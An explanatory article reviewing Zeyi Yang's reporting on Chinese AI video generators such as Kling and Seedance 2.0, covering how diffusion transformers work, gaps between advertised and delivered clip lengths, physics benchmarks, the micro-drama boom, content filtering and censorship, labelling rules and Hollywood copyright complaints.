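# Zeyi Yang's reporting on Chinese AI video generators, from Kling to Seedance

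## The reporter, the Sora demo and the Chinese models that followed

A text-to-video model is an AI system that produces a video clip from a written description, called a prompt. On 15 February 2024 the US company OpenAI showed clips from one such model, Sora, but did not open it to the public until December. Within four months of the demo, two Chinese developers had announced rivals, and one of them, the short-video company Kuaishou, soon began letting people try its model, Kling.

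Zeyi Yang, a journalist who covers Chinese technology for American publications, was among the first to do so. He published the results of his hands-on test in June 2024. In March 2026 he returned to the subject in a different magazine, with a business story about ByteDance, which had just released a video model called Seedance 2.0. ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

### Yang's posts and articles

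Yang studied at Peking University and earned a master's degree in journalism and international affairs at Columbia. According to Roush (2021), in *Protocol hires Yang to cover China technology*, he became a reporting fellow at the technology publication Rest of World in June 2020, freelanced for newspapers in Asia, and arranged and interpreted interviews with residents of Wuhan for reporters at other outlets. Protocol, a technology news site, hired him in January 2021. He then moved to MIT Technology Review as its reporter on technology in China and East Asia. The magazine's staff biography, *Zeyi Yang*, lists semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media among his subjects. He therefore came to video generators as a China reporter with a wide beat. His work does not offer a specialist's review of image quality, but he could use a Chinese app and interview its Chinese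 users.

At MIT Technology Review, Yang wrote the weekly newsletter China Report, where the Kling test appeared. Later in 2024 he left for WIRED. Roush's *Wired hires four new editorial staffers* reprints the memo in which Katie Drummond, WIRED's global editorial director, introduced him as a senior writer covering China for the business desk. In August 2025, Yang and his colleague Louise Matsakis were launching a WIRED newsletter called Made in China (Hickey, 2025, *Numlock Sunday*).

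His coverage of Chinese video generators consists of two articles:

- **18 June 2024, MIT Technology Review.** "I tested out a buzzy new text-to-video AI model from China" is the web title of that week's China Report. Yang (2024) runs his own prompts through Kling, sets the results beside Sora's demo clips, and interviews an AI artist and a professor of media about what the tool is good for.
- **5 March 2026, WIRED.** "ByteDance's AI Ambitions Are Being Hampered by Compute Restraints and Copyright Concerns" deals with Seedance 2.0 and two things holding it back: complaints from copyright owners, and a shortage of compute, meaning the processing power needed to train and run a model. Yang has the sole byline, although he shares the newsletter with Matsakis.

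Yang's body of work on this subject is small. He does not seem to have reviewed Vidu (the other early Chinese rival to Sora), Hailuo (the video generator of the startup MiniMax) or any later version of Kling, and other reporters' articles are easily mistaken for his. Will Douglas Heaven covered the Sora demo for MIT Technology Review. Kyle Wiggers reported for TechCrunch on political censorship in a Chinese video model. The test of MiniMax's model most like Yang's test of Kling is Tom's Guide's *Forget Sora*, in which a reporter also signed up and typed in a handful of prompts. MIT Technology Review filled the China technology beat again in January 2025 when it hired Caiwei Chen, as Roush (2025) announced in *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter*.

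### From noise to a finished clip

Yang explains in one sentence that Kling, like Sora, combines a transformer with the diffusion models common in video generation. Engineers call this combination a diffusion transformer.

Diffusion is a way of making something out of noise by learning to remove noise. Training starts from real clips with captions. (OpenAI had a separate model write detailed captions for Sora's training videos, since the descriptions that come with online video are usually thin.) The developer mixes random noise into a clip and trains a neural network to estimate what the noise was. In the standard formulation the noisy clip is

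x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean clip, written as a long list of numbers, and ε is the random noise. As the step number t rises, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the clip is almost intact at the first step and almost pure static at the last. The network receives x_t, the step number and the caption, and returns an estimate of ε. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise, which is known because the developer added it. With enough clips, the network can keep improving only by learning regularities in how video looks, such as that fur moves with the cat or that a wet street reflects the neon signs above it.

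To generate a clip, the system runs this process backwards. It starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise given the user's prompt, removes a fraction of it, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. The early steps settle the layout of the scene and the broad motion, and the later steps add texture. In models of this type, all the frames emerge from the static together rather than one after another.

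The starting static is random, so the same prompt gives a different clip each time, and a tester who runs a prompt once sees only one of a wide range of possible results. To make the clip follow the prompt, many systems run the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. Exaggerating it more ties the clip more closely to the wording but makes the results somewhat less varied and natural. No step checks the clip against the prompt item by item, so the clip can leave out something the prompt asked for.

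Working directly on pixels would be too slow to be practical. A five-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second has 150 frames and, with three colour values per pixel, about 415 million numbers. Developers therefore train a separate encoder that compresses video into a much smaller array, the latent, and a decoder that expands a latent back into video. All the denoising happens on the latent. Kuaishou built an encoder and decoder for Kling that compress space and time together, which makes use of the similarity between neighbouring frames.

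The Chinese company Tencent later released a model called HunyuanVideo with open code. *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap* lists its parts: a video encoder-decoder, two text encoders, a time-step encoder and a transformer. The text encoders turn the prompt into numbers, and the time-step encoder supplies t, a measure of how much noise to expect. The transformer removes the noise, and the decoder turns the result into a watchable clip.

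The transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes fragments of words in a chatbot and patches in a video model. Each patch is a small block of the latent that covers part of the picture for a short time. An operation called attention calculates how much each patch should influence every other patch. If a cat runs behind a bush and comes out two seconds later, attention directly connects the patches from before and after, which helps keep the cat the same colour. Many earlier video models relied on convolutional networks, whose layers mainly connect neighbouring points, so distant moments influenced one another only weakly.

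Attention takes a lot of compute, though, which is why clip length is such a problem in this field. If the encoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and each patch covers a two-by-two square of the latent, the five-second clip above comes to about 137,000 patches. Attention then involves nearly 19 billion pairs at every layer and every step. A ten-second clip has twice the patches and four times the pairs. Developers can reduce this, but a longer or sharper clip always takes more compute, which is one reason a shortage of compute could become the subject of Yang's second article.

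It also qualifies a claim in his first, where Yang writes that the transformer helps Kling handle larger video files and "generate results more efficiently." The part about larger files is a fair summary, but "efficiently" is more doubtful if it suggests that the design is cheap to run. Diffusion transformers attract developers because spending more on data and compute tends to keep improving them.

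Vidu follows the same general approach as Sora and Kling. Newsgd's report on its unveiling describes its architecture, U-ViT, as the team's own combination of diffusion and transformer. Because the three models share this approach, architecture alone is a weak guide to which makes better video. Data, compute and tuning probably account for more of the difference, and companies disclose the least about those.

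None of these systems contains a physics engine. When leaves rustle convincingly in a Kling clip, the network has reproduced a pattern from its training videos without calculating wind or weight. People in the field often speak of such models "simulating" the physical world, which is defensible as a description of how the output looks, but the method doesn't guarantee accurate physics. OpenAI acknowledged at the time of the demo that Sora struggled with complex physics, cause and effect, and telling left from right.

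### The order of releases

The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | OpenAI shows clips from Sora |
| 27 April 2024 | The startup Shengshu and Tsinghua University announce Vidu in Beijing |
| 6 June 2024 | Kuaishou announces Kling and soon begins admitting testers |
| 1 August 2024 | Vidu opens to users |
| 9 December 2024 | OpenAI opens Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in the US and Canada |
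| February 2026 | ByteDance releases Seedance 2.0 in China |

The demo was poorly received in China, where, according to the South China Morning Post, it made the country look like a laggard again. The first Chinese response, Vidu, came ten weeks later. Cheng (2024), in *China's first Sora-level text-to-video large model Vidu unveiled*, reported the announcement from the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Kling followed in June, when Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024) described it as another Chinese entry in a race that several firms had already joined.

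Vidu was announced about six weeks before Kling, but people could use Kling first. Global Times' *China unveils advanced Text-to-Video AI Models, rivaling OpenAI’s Sora* (2024) dates Vidu's opening to 1 August, by which time Yang had already published his test of Kling. Sora, which both companies were trying to match, reached paying subscribers six months after Kling's announcement. The difference between announcement and release is decisive for a reporter, because an announcement offers only the clips that the company has picked.

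Yang opens his article with a stronger claim, that Kling was the first text-to-video model freely available for the public to test. Taken literally, that is wrong. A demo and code for CogVideo, an open-source model that took Chinese prompts, went online in 2022, and the US company Runway opened its Gen-2 model to the public in 2023. Yang seems to have meant only the models built to match Sora, which would make the claim much more plausible, since he compares Kling with Sora throughout the rest of the article.

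A week after Kling's release, Yang notes, the California startup Luma AI opened a comparable model to the public. He also mentions reports that ByteDance was preparing its own tool. ByteDance launched a video app in August 2024, and MiniMax released its model around the start of September. Guizang, a Beijing AI artist whom Yang interviewed under his online alias, had correctly predicted that there would be plenty of choice by the end of the year. Sora's demo had done much to create this market, but Sora wasn't released to the public until December, after these competitors.

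ByteDance released the first Seedance model in June 2025, and OpenAI followed with Sora 2 that September. Seedance 2.0 came out the next February. Its technical paper, *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026), was published in April and lists 170 authors besides the team itself. By then OpenAI was winding Sora down. It closed the app on 26 April 2026 and cut off outside developers' access on 24 September. Kling reached version 4.0 in October 2026, so Yang's test compares a Kling model that is now several generations old with a competitor that has since been discontinued.

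## What the makers claimed and what Yang's test produced

In a press release of 10 June 2024, Kuaishou (2024) announced that Kling could generate videos of up to two minutes, twice as long as Sora's longest demo clips, at 1080p and 30 frames a second. Yang, who got access through a waitlist, received five-second clips at 720p. Each took about three minutes to generate.

Yang's clips lasted five seconds, a twenty-fourth of the claimed two minutes. The claimed 1080p frames (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) have 2.25 times as many pixels as the 720p frames he got (1,280 by 720). Yang doesn't give the frame rate, but if it was the same, a clip at the full claimed length and resolution would have 54 times as many pixels as each of his.

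The difference in compute is probably much larger. Kuaishou describes Kling's attention as "full", so without shortcuts, 54 times as many patches would mean about 2,900 (54 squared) times as many pairs of patches. That may be why Kuaishou didn't offer two-minute clips to the public.

Kuaishou's claim could still be true, since it described what the model could do, and the company may well have produced two-minute clips in-house. But Kuaishou gave the two-minute figure and invited people to apply for a trial in the same press release, without mentioning a five-second limit. Anyone who applied because of that release would have expected longer clips.

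In a second press release, on 9 July, Kuaishou (2024) announced that it had raised the limit on single clips to ten seconds, which it called the longest then available to ordinary users. It had also added a way to extend a finished clip to a total of about three minutes. Within five weeks of the launch, a user could therefore make a Kling video longer than two minutes, but only by extending a shorter one. According to The Decoder's *Impressive Kling AI video generator now available internationally* (2024), the free allowance on the improved model was three ten-second clips a day.

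Vidu's makers had promised less, and their product came closer to what they promised. Their technical paper, *Vidu* (2024), describes 1080p clips of up to 16 seconds from a single generation. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Startup Unveils AI Video Software to Rival OpenAI's Sora* (2024) reported that this was about a quarter of Sora's length, but four times what Pika and Runway's Gen-2, the leading public tools of the day, could produce. Global Times reported that when Vidu opened to users on 1 August, they could choose between clips of four and eight seconds, at up to 1080p.

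| Model | Claimed | First available to users | Shortfall in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 2 minutes, 1080p, 30 frames a second (June 2024) | 5 seconds, 720p (June 2024) | 24 times |
| Vidu | 16 seconds, 1080p (April 2024) | 4 or 8 seconds, up to 1080p (August 2024) | 2 to 4 times |

OpenAI did much the same. The version of Sora it released in December 2024 made clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length of the longest demos.

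As of late 2026, the longest single clip from the two leading Chinese products is 30 seconds. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, released in July 2026, generates that length in one run. Kling AI advertises 30-second clips in its app-store listing, in 1080p or 4K, with extension to three minutes. These clips are six times as long as what Yang received and have a higher resolution. They are a quarter of the length Kuaishou claimed in June 2024, if that claim meant a single run.

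### The five prompts

Yang's article shows the results of five prompts. Three come from OpenAI's demo of Sora: a snowy Tokyo street with cherry petals in the wind, a woman in a leather jacket and a red dress walking past neon signs, and a tabby cat running through a garden. The fourth, an astronaut riding a horse in space, refers to a well-known picture from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

Reusing the prompts let readers compare the clips with ones they remembered, but it didn't quite test the two models under the same conditions. Kling did not accept prompts written entirely in English, so a user had to translate them or add a Chinese word or two. Yang doesn't record which he did. At the end of the article he invites readers to send him prompts of under 200 characters, and the cat prompt is about three times that long in English, so Kling probably worked from a translation. Sora probably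 did not work from the English text alone either. fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), an interview with an early user, describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT expanded each prompt before Sora generated anything.

Yang liked that the clips stayed close to the prompts and that the physics seemed right to him, citing the camera movement, the ruffling leaves, and the way the horse and astronaut turn to reveal the Earth behind them. He also found the three-minute wait acceptable. At 36 seconds of waiting per second of video, Kling was not slow by the standards of that spring. Patrick Cederberg of the Toronto production company Shy Kids, an early Sora user, reported waiting 10 to 20 minutes for clips of up to 20 seconds, mostly at a lower resolution. For a full 20-second clip, that is 30 to 60 seconds of waiting per second of video.

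Yang complained that the clips looked blurry and grainy, that Kling sometimes failed to follow a major request in the prompt, and that little could happen in five seconds. He considered the short length the biggest limit on the tool's usefulness.

Two of the complaints are hard to assess. The cat prompt asks for "a grainy texture" and, a little later, for a clear and sharp shot, so some of the grain in that clip may come from the prompt. Readers could not judge the blur themselves because the newsletter reproduced the clips as animated GIFs, which degrade video. Yang gives no example of an ignored request, and the complaint fits poorly with his praise a paragraph earlier, where he says none of the clips strays far from its prompt. He may have had other, unpublished clips in mind.

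In his fifth prompt, Yang told Kling that its own release had made short videos easier to produce, and asked it to show what society would look like as a result. The clip he got had "impressive hands" but didn't answer the question. This is weak evidence about Kling because the prompt doesn't describe a scene that the model could have shown, though it makes a good closing joke. Kuaishou itself told visitors at a Shanghai conference in July to use simple words and short, plain sentences, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's text-to-video model Kling introduces new short video generation feature* (2024). It also warned that the model was poor with numbers, so a request for ten puppies might not produce ten. Visitors who typed "a panda eating salmon" got a video that matched the prompt almost exactly.

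### First attempts against chosen clips

Yang acknowledged the main weakness of his comparison. OpenAI had picked which Sora clips to release, so they were probably better than average. Yang, however, showed the first clip Kling made from each prompt, and he rarely included the stock phrases, such as "8k, photorealism", that users add to improve the picture.

If a model's clips for one prompt vary at random in quality, the first attempt falls on average at the 50th percentile of what the model can do, the best of ten at about the 91st, and the best of a hundred at the 99th. Two identical models would therefore look quite different if a company showed the best of ten clips from one and a journalist showed the first clip from the other. OpenAI also chose which prompts to publish and presumably picked ones that Sora handled well, which would have put Kling at a disadvantage.

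Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many clips it discarded. The closest comparison is Shy Kids' short film *Air Head*, which used Sora for all its footage. Cederberg told fxguide that the team generated perhaps 300 times as much material as it used, but his other figures imply a lower ratio. He described hundreds of clips of 10 to 20 seconds for a minute and a half of film, and 500 clips of 15 seconds would give a ratio of about 83 to 1. Filmmakers also discard good shots that don't fit the story. Even so, both ratios are far from one attempt per prompt.

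Yang's comparison therefore put Kling at a disadvantage. First-attempt clips that hold up against selected ones are better evidence of a model's quality than the same clips in a company's demo. Vidu's makers had run a similar comparison in their paper, entering two of Sora's published prompts into Vidu and concluding that the results were to some extent comparable. Unlike Yang, they chose which of their model's clips to show and had a stake in its success.

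Reusing famous prompts can make a test less reliable because developers can practise on them. The live demonstration at Vidu's launch included a clip of a car on a mountain road that was nearly identical to one of Sora's. There is no evidence that Kuaishou tuned Kling on the Tokyo street or cat prompts, but ruling that out would have required new prompts.

Five prompts and one judge were enough to establish facts about the service. Yang needed only one clip to learn that Kling was open to outsiders, that its clips were limited to five seconds and that it took minutes to run. The test also showed that a person without special skill could get a recognisable astronaut on a horse at the first try, which no company demo could have shown.

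Yang's tests can't give a success rate. Even if Kling followed all four of the descriptive prompts perfectly, it could still fail on about half of all such prompts, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, surveyed 89 papers on video generation and warned that tests with fewer than 100 samples per model, which many researchers use, are likely to give biased results. They also found that untrained judges interpret the criteria in their own ways, and that clear definitions and worked examples largely fix this. Yang had no second judge and no written criteria. The Markup was more explicit about such limits in its later *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026), where it used nine prompts and said the test was not a comprehensive assessment. Yang did link to a collection of Kling clips,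 including failures, compiled by a Chinese open-source community, which gave readers a wider sample than his own.

Yang also asked Guizang, the Beijing AI artist, who had been testing Kling since its release and had compiled direct comparisons with Sora. Guizang thought Kling's general abilities were good enough, and that it did well at simulating physics and natural environments, which he considered the core of a video model. He found it weaker aesthetically, in composition and colour grading, but expected Kuaishou to fix that quickly. His judgement on aesthetics deserves some caution because Sora was still closed to the public. Most of what he could compare was OpenAI's published clips, and a company is likely to publish its best-looking ones. That selection would exaggerate a gap in aesthetics more than almost any other.

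### Kling's physics under stricter tests

Yang and Guizang agreed about the physics, the part of their verdict that other people have tested properly. For *Towards World Simulator*, Meng, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws, each with an outcome that a viewer can check. An egg thrown hard at a rock, for instance, should break and leave the rock intact. An automatic system scored clips from eight models between 0 and 1, and three people scored a sample to check the system. Kling came second with 0.49, behind Runway's Gen-3 with 0.51. The human judges gave Kling 0.44.

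So Guizang was right that Kling did well, if he meant by the standards of 2024, but in absolute terms it did badly. Kling's egg bounced off the rock like a rubber ball, and none of the models could make a glass ball sink in water. Kling scored highest in optics, at 0.58, and lowest in material properties, at 0.40. This probably explains why Yang saw so little wrong, since his prompts called for reflections, neon light, leaves and a moving camera, and nothing in them had to break, spill or collide.

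*T2VPhysBench* (2025) tested Kling and Sora on identical prompts, with neither company choosing the clips, which Yang could not have done in June 2024. Three student annotators judged each model on 84 prompts based on twelve laws of physics. A clear violation earned 0.25 and a largely correct clip 0.5. Kling averaged 0.35 and Sora 0.28, while the best of the ten models, Alibaba's Wan 2.1, reached 0.42. The gap between Kling and Sora is too small to show much, but it doesn't support the idea that Sora was far ahead on physics. Kling scored 0.52 on Newton's laws and only 0.17 on conservation laws, such as the rule that pouring water from one glass to another must not change the amount. Naming the relevant law in the prompt helped in a few cases, but in most it made no difference or made the results worse.

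Both studies came out after Yang's article and may have used later versions of Kling, so the version he tried may have performed worse than their results suggest. "The physics seem right" is a fair description of his clips, but it would be misleading as a description of Kling in general.

### The short-video forecasts

Yang thought the five-second limit was Kling's biggest drawback, but Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University who studies AI and media, saw a use for it. He told Yang that longer clips are more likely to contain errors and inconsistencies, so Shen expected the technology to affect short video more than film. He said Chinese short-video platforms often judge a video by how many people are still watching after three or five seconds, so a good five-second clip could transform the work of short-video creators.

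The second step of that argument is weaker than the first. A strong opening keeps people watching only if something follows it, and a creator with a five-second clip still needs the rest of the video. Instead, micro-dramas grew, which are short serials made for phone screens that string many clips together into episodes of a few minutes. A three-minute episode needs at least 36 five-second clips or six 30-second clips, not counting any that are discarded.

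AI has quickly taken over much of micro-drama production. Zhang (2026), in *China Focus*, reports that China produced 490,000 new micro-dramas in the first nine months of 2026, about 15 times the total for all of 2025, and that more than 90 per cent of them were made using AI. Chen (2026), in *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*, cites a broadcasting official who gave the same share for 430,000 titles in eight months.

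The 90 per cent share is doubtful, however. Lu (2026), in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*, gives quarterly figures from an industry association: 122,000 AI titles out of 128,000 in the first quarter, and 153,000 out of 239,000 in the second. That makes 275,000 out of 367,000 for the half-year, or 75 per cent. For AI titles to make up 90 per cent of 490,000 by September, the industry would have needed at least 166,000 more of them in the third quarter, but these figures leave room for only about 123,000 new titles of any kind. The two sets of figures can't both be right unless they count different things. The association's count of live-action titles also jumps from about 6,000 to 86,000 between quarters, which looks more like a change in counting than a real increase in production. The number of AI titles is better supported. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment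 industry on its head* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,600 a day for the first half of the year, or roughly 290,000, which is close to the association's total.

Even at 75 per cent, Shen's forecast of a large effect on short video has come true. Not all of these titles are made with Kling, but DoNews' *Kling 4.0上线后可灵AI流水实现提升，用户规模与ARPPU同步增长* lists short dramas among the current model's uses. His comparison with film is still unresolved, because none of these figures cover cinema.

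Counting titles also overstates what audiences have accepted. At the conference Zhang covered, Huang Qiang, a vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, said that only about 2,450 of the 490,000 micro-dramas, or 0.5 per cent, became hits. He said that at Kunlun, even with the best models, a batch of 100 AI clips has never yielded a good drama more than 20 per cent of the time, and he blames the way studios organise the work. There is some evidence that AI-generated titles are popular in animation, where viewers would mind AI least. Gizmodo's *As That Whole 'Tilly Norwood' Thing Peters Out*, citing the Financial Times, reports that 89 of Douyin's top 100 animated titles in May 2026 were AI-generated.

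Guizang predicted that AI would help creators as a productivity tool in the short term. In the long run, he worried that platforms such as Kuaishou and Douyin would generate videos themselves, tailored to each user, and depend less on their star creators.

The first stage has largely happened. Lu describes an office worker, known online as A Yan, who began making AI videos in April 2026. He spent about a month and just over 10,000 yuan ($1,500) on a series about mythological heroes, and gained a million followers within two weeks of releasing it. He now earns several times as much each month from videos as from his office job. Most of those who have lost out so far are people neither Guizang nor Shen mentioned. ChinaTechNews quotes an actress whose short-drama work has almost disappeared this year because the companies that used to hire her have switched to AI.

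The second stage has not happened, at least not in the form Guizang described. Platforms still pay creators. Douyin signed A Yan to an exclusive deal after his second video became popular, Kuaishou offers cash and extra exposure for good AI videos, and Hongguo, ByteDance's micro-drama app, has set aside 3 million yuan for AI projects. That money also ties creators more closely to the platforms. ByteDance now owns a leading video model and two of the apps where people watch the results, so it has most of what it would need to do what Guizang feared, but none of the 2026 figures include videos that a platform generated for an individual viewer.

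## Who could use the models and what they refused to make

To use Kling, Yang had to download Kuaishou's video-editing app, register with a Chinese phone number, join a waitlist and fill in another form through Kuaishou's user feedback groups. The app was Kuaiying, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024). Yang published his results 12 days after Kuaishou announced the model, so he can't have waited long. But the phone number requirement alone shut out most people outside China, and those who got in had to write at least part of the prompt in Chinese.

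### From waitlist to open sign-up

Those steps are hard to reconcile with Yang's description of Kling as the first text-to-video model "freely available for the public to test." Runway and Pika already had public generators, so Kling was first only among the models built to match Sora, and people had to apply for access. Caixin described the June trial as invitation-only, and TechNode still described it that way three weeks after Yang's article.

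The word "freely" fits Luma's model better, since anyone could sign up for it when it came out a week after Kling. ByteDance had already unveiled a tool, though Yang mentions only that it was preparing one. Caixin reports that ByteDance's Dreamina site presented a model in late March that made clips of three to six seconds, about as long as those Yang got from Kling.

Kuaishou removed most of the barriers within seven weeks of the announcement. The web version, launched in early July, still required a Chinese phone number, but on 24 July Kuaishou opened Kling worldwide to anyone with an email address, as Digital Trends' *This new AI video generator just completely outdid Sora* reported. According to The Decoder, each user got 66 free credits a day. KrASIA's *Kuaishou's Kling AI video generator launches globally to challenge OpenAI's Sora* found that the same prompt now gave comparable clips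 in English and Mandarin, after a wait of about five minutes. From then on, "freely available" was accurate, though Kuaishou kept the Chinese version on a separate site.

### The queue for Seedance 2.0

ByteDance also released Seedance 2.0 first in China. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that open testing began on Jimeng, the Chinese counterpart of Dreamina, on a Saturday in February 2026, five days before the official launch. Users paid in points, and the more expensive memberships came with faster processing and higher resolution. When Yang wrote about the model for WIRED in March, it was still available only in apps for the Chinese market, and resellers were offering accounts.

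Users with an account still had to wait in a queue. In the test Yang describes, a request started at place 90,985 with an estimated wait of four hours. Two hours later, the estimated wait had risen to six hours.

The first estimate implies that ByteDance expected to clear about 22,700 requests an hour, or six every second. After two hours, the wait should have been half over, but the expected total had doubled to eight hours. Paid priority may explain part of this, because paying customers who arrive later can go ahead of someone waiting at the standard speed, and an estimate based on the current queue would not include them. ByteDance may also have had less spare computing capacity than it expected, which would fit the shortage that Yang's article is about.

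A 15-second clip cost about $2, or 13 cents a second. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives a higher price of 30 cents a second, or $4.50 for the same length, at Higgsfield, a company that sells access to other developers' models.

ByteDance had planned to launch the model globally in mid-March, through its cloud platform BytePlus for businesses and a separate app for consumers. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, citing The Information, reported that the company had postponed the launch while its lawyers dealt with the complaints. On 16 March, 11 days after Yang's article, sources close to the company confirmed the pause in Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

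The pause was short, and by the end of the month ByteDance was adding Seedance 2.0 to the paid version of CapCut, its video-editing app for users outside China. Seedance reached users abroad about seven weeks after its Chinese launch, roughly the same delay as Kling's. Unlike Kling's foreign release, Seedance's came with a list of things users could not make.

### Where a service can stop a video

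A content check can act on the prompt, on the finished clip, or on the platform where someone posts it.

Checking the prompt takes little computing because the service hasn't generated anything yet. The service can compare the text with a list of banned terms, or run a classifier (a model trained to sort requests into allowed and forbidden) on the text and any uploaded picture. But this check covers only the request. A user can describe a famous person without naming them, and an innocent prompt can produce a forbidden image.

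Checking the clip catches some of those cases, but by then the company has already paid for the compute. A diffusion model removes the noise from all the frames together, so there is little to inspect until late in the process. This probably explains a complaint Yang reports from Seedance users, whose clips reached 99 per cent and were then rejected. A real face, a film character or a political subject could each cause this rejection, so a user who has queued for hours can't tell which part of the prompt to change.

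Platforms can check videos from any source, including foreign models and software that people run on their own computers. But they can only check a video after it has been made, and if one platform removes it, the user may still be able to upload it to another.

The video model has no obvious mechanism for rejecting a prompt, since it turns noise into a clip whatever the prompt is. So when a request to Kling or Seedance is refused, the refusal most likely comes from software the company put around the model.

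### Political prompts

Yang's Kling article reports no test of political prompts, although he had covered the subject two years earlier in *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2022). That article describes ERNIE-ViLG, an image generator from the Chinese search company Baidu. The demo rejected the names of Chinese political leaders and the words "Tiananmen Square". It accepted "democracy" and "government" on their own but blocked some phrases that contained them, such as "British government", so it was hard for users to guess what it would block.

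Kyle Wiggers ran the equivalent test on Kling for TechCrunch on 24 July 2024, the day it opened worldwide. He got a nonspecific error message when he asked for democracy in China, the Tiananmen Square protests, or President Xi Jinping walking down a street. But Kling also animates still pictures, and it animated a portrait of Xi as long as the accompanying text didn't name him. Wiggers concluded that the filtering seemed to apply only to the prompt's text.

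The Xi prompt is the weakest evidence of political censorship among the three, because a service might block all living politicians to prevent deepfakes. That policy wouldn't explain the other two refusals, since those prompts name nobody. A stricter test would have paired each prompt with a similar one about another country, to see whether Kling blocked political prompts in general or only those about Chinese politics.

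*InfoOps Bench* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for text models, using claims critical of China and harmless political ones. Compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the China-critical claims for ten of the 19 models, but 64 points lower for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, so at least part of the censorship came from the service around the model. The study didn't cover video generators, but it shows how much a control group could have added to Wiggers's three prompts.

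Wiggers was also using the version for foreign users. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Kuaishou may therefore have had no duty under those measures to filter the international site. Perhaps it reused the Chinese filter, or judged that a clip of Xi made abroad could still cause it trouble at home.

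Other companies later closed the gap that Wiggers had found. All Global News' *Chinese AI Video Startup Blocks Sensitive Images* summarises TechCrunch's 2025 tests of the Chinese startup Sand AI, whose service blocked politically sensitive pictures that users uploaded. MiniMax's Hailuo also blocked some images. TechCrunch found Sand AI's blocking on the version of its model, Magi-1, that the company hosts. Sand AI had also released Magi-1 under an open licence, so someone with enough computing power to run it independently could probably avoid the blocking.

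### China's labelling rules

A separate set of Chinese rules, in effect since 1 September 2025, requires AI-generated material to carry a visible label and a machine-readable mark in the file's metadata. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* explains that videos need clear labels at the beginning and end, and that platforms must also look for AI-generated material and label it, even when they only suspect that it is AI-generated. These rules apply to harmless videos too, and following them doesn't make forbidden political content legal.

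ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media in early 2026. Some came from Sora and Google's Veo, whose files don't carry the metadata that Chinese platforms look for. Others mixed real footage with generated elements, such as a real hillside under artificial clouds. People were also promoting Seedance 2.0 for its watermark-free downloads. Platforms have little reason to be strict about labelling, since they compete for the same videos and none wants to be the strictest.

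Shortly before the Lunar New Year, China's internet regulator announced that it had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illicit AI content and acted against more than 13,000 accounts. ChinaTalk calls this a drop in the bucket compared with the roughly 34 million videos posted on TikTok and 100 million on Meta's platforms in a single day. The comparison is poor because the removals were on Douyin, WeChat and Weibo, while TikTok and Meta's platforms don't operate in mainland China. The examples of missing labels are better evidence of weak enforcement.

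Political control seems much tighter. ChinaTalk rarely saw political dissent in AI videos on the same platforms, and saw no comic clips of Mao Zedong like those that circulate on Instagram. But unflattering AI videos about the United States spread without much trouble.

### Voices, faces and film characters

The first restrictions on Seedance 2.0 followed a demonstration by Pan Tianhong, a Chinese video creator known online as Tim who founded the technology channel Media Storm. He posted the video two days into the open test. Sixth Tone reports that, from a single photograph, the model had recreated his voice and his office and shown him from behind. He called the results "terrifying".

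Since a photograph contains no record of a voice, the most likely explanation is that ByteDance had trained the model on Pan's published videos and the model had linked his face to his voice and surroundings, although the demonstration alone doesn't prove this. ByteDance responded within days by blocking uploads of celebrity faces and requiring users to verify their identity before generating videos of themselves. These checks on user input would have stopped a stranger from repeating Pan's experiment with his photograph, but they didn't remove anything the model had learned about him.

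They also did nothing about fictional characters. Clips of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop and of superheroes in new combinations soon spread. On 12 February, the day of the official launch, the Motion Picture Association (2026), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale". SpaceDaily reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and likenesses.

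Disney was the first studio to send ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026). It complained about recognisable elements of Marvel and Star Wars. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures followed within days. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but didn't specify how.

On 20 February the association sent a letter of its own, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the association was still finding infringing clips on social media, wanted "far more than general statements", and gave ByteDance a week to list in writing what it had done. Some of these may have been older clips, so they don't show that ByteDance had changed nothing since the launch.

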